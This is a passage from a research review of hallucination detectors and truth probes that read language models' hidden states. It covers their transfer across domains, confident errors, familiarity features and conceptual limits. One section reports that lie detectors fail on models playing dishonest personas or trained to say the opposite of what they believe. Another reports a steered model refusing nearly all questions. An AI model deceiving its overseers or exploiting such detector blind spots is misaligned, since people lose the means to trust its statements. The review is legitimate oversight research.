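Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights.

For example, suppose two probes have weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. But if the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the covariance-weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The second number varies much less than the first, so the opposite weights on it have little effect on the scores.

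The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. That makes the 98% less surprising, since probe B is nearly perfect on its own domain and any probe that agrees with it must also do well. The similarity also has limited practical use, because computing it requires w_B, and training probe B requires labels from the new domain. A developer who has those labels can measure the transfer directly.

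### What closes the gap

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together. On each domain, including the two lying tests, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. They take this as evidence that general truth directions exist even where a probe trained on one domain fails on another. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained on all four question sets combined and also got strong, stable scores on each.

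In both cases, though, the training data included examples from the domain under test. A probe's weighted sum can combine directions that each matter in only one domain, so the probe can do well on every domain in its training data and still fail on a new one. A fairer test leaves one domain out of training and tests the probe on it. Mrykhin and Malykh did this with only three datasets, and the probe was close to chance. Mixing training domains is therefore a good way to cover formats that a developer can list in advance, but there is little evidence that it helps with unforeseen ones.

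In a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Preiß trained a detector on three benchmarks in turn: HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact, a set of longer texts with planted errors (for example, "empty" instead of "full" in a sentence about an atom's outer shell). The detector passes every layer's hidden state through the same small network and then weights the layers. When trained on HaluEval, it had an F1 of 0.79 on HaluEval, 0.55 on ReFact and 0.42 on TruthfulQA.

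After training the detector on one benchmark, Preiß trained it on a second, and in some runs kept the layer weights from the first fixed. The table shows two variants of the detector, one of which compares the layers by cosine similarity.

| F1 on benchmarks other than the last one used in training | One benchmark | Two in sequence | Two, with layer weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer comparison | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
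| With cosine comparison | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

One variant improves by 0.04 and the other gets worse by 0.03 to 0.05. Both remain far below the 0.71 and 0.72 they reach on their own training benchmark. The improvement may reflect what the detector retained from its first round of training rather than transfer, because the average includes the benchmark used in that round. F1 also depends on the threshold, so part of the original gap may come from shifted scores, as with logistic regression on SQuAD.

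In Kossen and colleagues' tests, which covered only question answering, probes trained to predict semantic entropy transferred better than probes trained to predict correctness. The semantic entropy probes also need no labels from the new domain.

The closest evidence on refitting a detector with a few local labels comes from TSV. On TriviaQA, the transferred version scores 0.798 and one trained with all the labels scores 0.872. Training a new TSV with 64 TriviaQA labels, plus the usual validation set and unlabelled answers, closes 57% of that gap. Park and colleagues trained the new version from scratch. Nobody in these studies tested whether starting from the transferred detector would work better, or tried refitting where the initial gap is large, such as when moving from trivia to documents.

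A developer with about a hundred labeled answers from the new subject or format should probably use them first to test the existing detector. If it still ranks answers well, a new threshold may be enough. A hundred answers are far too few to tell whether refitting has raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84.

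## Which errors does it miss, and what is it reading?

A hundred labelled answers from a new subject show roughly how well a probe ranks errors there on average, but not which errors it misses. The errors it misses depend on which properties of an answer it detects in the hidden states. Training doesn't determine which ones it detects, because several properties tend to correlate with an answer being wrong.

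There are four main candidates: truth itself, the model's belief, its uncertainty or familiarity with the subject, and surface features of the text.

| What the probe reads | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Any | None |
| Belief | "Sydney", from a model that represents Canberra as the capital | "Sydney", from a model that represents Sydney as the capital |
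| Uncertainty or familiarity | An invented birthday for an obscure person | A popular misconception about a famous one |
| Surface features | A wrong answer that is unusually long | A wrong answer worded like a right one |

At best, a probe can detect a conflict between the text and what the model has learned. It cannot detect truth itself, because its score depends only on the model's weights and the text. The score stays the same when events after training make a sentence false.

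The other three signals (belief, uncertainty and familiarity) are hard to tell apart because they are usually correlated. A model tends to have correct beliefs about familiar subjects and to be confident about them. Experiments that separate the three suggest that most probes detect a mixture, much of it uncertainty and familiarity. Better training data can produce a probe that tracks belief more closely.

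### Errors that a model repeats

The hardest errors to catch are the ones a model makes confidently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study one kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's most likely answer to a question and sample 15 more. If the first answer is wrong and all 16 mean the same thing, they call the error self-consistent.

One study counted self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

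Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models and two question sets. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
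| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect self-consistent errors, because their entropy is zero and so never higher than that of a correct answer. If 92% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.92/2 = 0.46.

The probes' scores drop by about 0.10 to 0.14 but stay well above chance, so the hidden states contain some evidence of error that repeated answers don't. However, the probes in the right-hand column were trained with self-consistent errors as their only examples of wrong answers. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse on them.

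The last row adds a probe on a second model that reads the same answer. This helps because models differ in their confident errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. In Tan and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own hidden states. The Llama probe can't read Qwen's uncertainty, so its advantage presumably comes from Llama's greater knowledge. Adding a second model won't help with misconceptions that both models learned.

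### Real associations and pure inventions

A model can also be confidently wrong because it applies a real association it has learned to the wrong question. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. This association gives the right answer when someone asks where Obama worked as a community organiser, but the wrong one when they ask where he was born (Honolulu). By contrast, if a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and answers "Portland" when asked where she was born, it has made up the answer entirely.

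In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call these associated and unassociated hallucinations. To sort wrong answers into the two groups, they block the model from passing information from the subject's name to later tokens and measure how much its output probabilities change. An error is associated if the change is larger than the average for correct answers. With LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers (16%) were associated.

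They tested each kind of error against an equal number of correct answers:

| Detector | LLaMA-3-8B, inventions | LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors | Mistral-7B, inventions | Mistral-7B, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

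The bottom row uses only page views, not the model. Flagging answers about subjects with few page views detects LLaMA's inventions with an AUROC of 0.87, so a probe could get most of the way to 0.93 by recognising which subjects are famous. Page views don't help detect associated errors, because these, like correct answers, tend to concern well-known subjects.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether the result is true. This fits their results, but the contrast partly results from their method, because they selected the associated errors by their internal similarity to correct answers. Their last-token probe also reads only the final layer, which is often not the best one. The score of 0.69 is weak but above chance, so the probe picks up something besides recall.

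Associated errors are more common on popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were inventions and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed, 34% were inventions and 14% were associated errors, so associated errors made up about three in ten of all errors. A detector tested mostly on obscure subjects will therefore look better than it is on popular ones.

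### How a model represents familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found direct evidence that models represent whether an entity is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states of Gemma 2 models into separate features, then looked for ones that respond differently to known and unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

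Some features worked for all four entity types, and the best were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model made up facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

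The "unknown" feature seems to interfere with recall. Strengthening it makes later layers attend less to the name, so they extract fewer facts about it.

They also looked for features that predict wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732 before the model began its answer. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It seems to represent "unknown" much more than "false". A detector based on such features should catch many invented answers, but there is no reason to expect it to flag "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, because Obama is a very familiar name.

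### Fine-tuning does not remove the problem

Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions when it would have invented an answer, and to keep answering the questions it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of the time when it would have invented an answer. It refused only 28% of the time when it would have made an associated error, about as often as when it would have been correct (29.5%). Training it directly on associated errors raised its refusal rate on new ones only to 33%.

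Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. They added LoRA adapters and a linear probe to ten open models, trained them to make this prediction before answering multiple-choice questions, and tested them on questions from different topics.

Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

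consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but if the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01.

The correlation between the models' stated estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, but the predictions still failed on confident errors. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model often predicted high accuracy on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

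That floor is what we would expect from a model that knows how its answers are distributed but not which one is right. If it treats each option i as correct with probability pᵢ, then its expected accuracy is

Σᵢ pᵢ × pᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ²

With four options, this sum is smallest when each has a probability of 0.25, which gives 0.25. In the example above it is 0.94, even if the most probable option is wrong. A model can predict an accuracy near zero only if it has some evidence against its most probable option.

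On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were, because their difficulty fell between levels used in training. Models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency instead when tested on science or medicine. Across individual questions, too, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the distance from the training data grew.

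A model can learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, even when it gets them wrong confidently, but what it learns applies mainly to questions similar to its training examples. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer learning someone's track record. Their study covers only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, so the results might differ for open-ended answers.

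Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't remove the problem. A developer who knows which confident errors matter in a particular field can include them in the training data, which would probably help with similar errors.

### Do probes follow a role the model is playing?

In role-play, a model can say things it would not normally treat as true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one sentence telling the model to play a dishonest person stopped ordinary truth probes from working.

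In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The readings of linear truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these statements. Such a probe would be a poor hallucination detector in applications where the model plays characters.

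von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show that much of this depends on how a probe was trained. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from an ordinary assistant, and half from the same models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as an assistant.

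Researchers tested earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on Llama-3.3-70B. Most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. But in that test, a probe can succeed just by detecting whether the prompt describes a character. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same character prompt, three of the earlier probes scored below chance (0.33 to 0.44), while two others stayed at about 0.9.

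Another test shows that some of these probes were reading whether an answer followed instructions rather than whether it was true. The model is asked for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" follows the instruction but is wrong. Nearly all the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The one exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests.

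von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple true and false statements, adding examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer. It scored a perfect 1.0 on the bracket test, which isn't surprising, since its training data was designed to break the link between truth and obedience. The better evidence is its score of 0.976 on true and false answers after the same character prompt, because its training data included no such characters.

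This suggests that a model's usual belief can still be read from its hidden states while it plays a role, at least for facts it knows well, and that better training examples can matter more than a more complex classifier. But the researchers selected questions for which the model's usual belief is true, so the test can't show whether the probe would catch an error that the model believes. They also expect that other misleading cues remain. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such cues, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

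Prompted role-play may also be easier to detect than trained deception. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, judging by their written reasoning. Every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

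### What failed steering means

Roy and colleagues tested whether they could correct a model's wrong answers by pushing its hidden states along the direction that a probe had found to separate right answers from wrong ones. In each of their seven models, they added or subtracted this direction at one layer, just before the model began to answer, at six strengths. They report that no wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

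They suggest that the probe's direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the intervention may have been too crude. Their experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

A third explanation is that the models often didn't know the answers. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* that steering adds no facts. They therefore test interventions only on questions that a model answers correctly in at least four of five samples, and then induce errors, for instance by putting a few questions with wrong answers in the prompt. Roy and colleagues didn't select questions this way, and the weakest of their models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly.

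Even so, a result of exactly zero is surprising. At the accuracy Roy and colleagues report, the seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total. We would expect a disturbance strong enough to change many of those answers to make a few of them right by luck. The intervention may have barely affected the output, or it may have damaged it. Roy and colleagues steered the main hidden state. Simhi and colleagues found that steering there harmed the model's general ability to write, and that steering the output of the attention blocks (the parts of each layer that move information between tokens) worked better.

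Ghosh's experiment is more informative about causes, though it covers only the effect of playing a role. Removing the truth directions from the hidden states reduced the role's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer predicted that answer well, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the role's effect. Ghosh is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect.

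A probe can still be a useful detector if it reads a signal that accompanies errors without causing them, just as a barometer helps predict storms. But with a new prompt, subject or round of training, the signal can stop accompanying errors without any visible sign.

The causal evidence is stronger for familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues could make a model refuse to answer or invent an answer by changing one feature. This change controls whether the model attempts an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

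### Conceptual objections

Some critics argue that these failures come from the method itself. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reported that SAPLMA and CCS, the method based on statements and their negations, failed to generalise in basic ways. They argued that such methods would probably fail to measure a model's beliefs even if it has them. (They also rejected common arguments that language models can't have beliefs, and treated the question as an empirical one.)

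Many properties fit the same labels. Suppose every true statement in the training set is also widely repeated online, and no false one is. A probe for "true" and a probe for "widely repeated" would then get identical training scores. They would give different results on popular misconceptions, where a reliable detector would be especially valuable.

In practice, the remedy is to add examples that separate the two properties. Von Klinski and colleagues regard the failures they found as evidence for some of these concerns, but their own probe shows that the remedy can work. It only works for rival properties that someone has thought of, so a probe with a good score could always be tracking another one. A developer can use a probe without settling whether the model has beliefs, but needs to test it on the kinds of error that a probe tracking one of the likely rivals would miss.

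In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues made a related objection to unsupervised probes, arguing that methods such as CCS find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, which need not be knowledge. The CCS loss can't prevent this. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of words, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probabilities don't depend on which answer is true.

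A linear probe can use only properties that the hidden states represent in a suitable form. It may not be able to use an odd rule like this one, but it could use the opinion of someone quoted in the prompt. A few dozen labels would be enough to show that a probe is counting words, but not that it is reading a property that nearly always agrees with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore still applies to supervised probes.

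In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can be a perfect truth detector. The argument follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't fully define truth for its own sentences. Consider the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way.

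Allowing scores between 0 and 1 removes only some of the contradictions. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score 0.5, because its score x has to equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" is still contradictory. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and otherwise it is false and should score 0.

Jansma also tried paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores for the paradoxical ones followed no clear pattern. It classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem.

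The argument is sound, but it applies to any judge whose verdicts a sentence can describe, including a human fact-checker. It shows that the probe must fail on some sentences, but we can't use it to estimate how many errors the probe will miss in ordinary text. Errors such as an invented birthday or a wrong capital don't refer to the probe's score. Jansma accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases, and a detector that makes some mistakes can still be useful.
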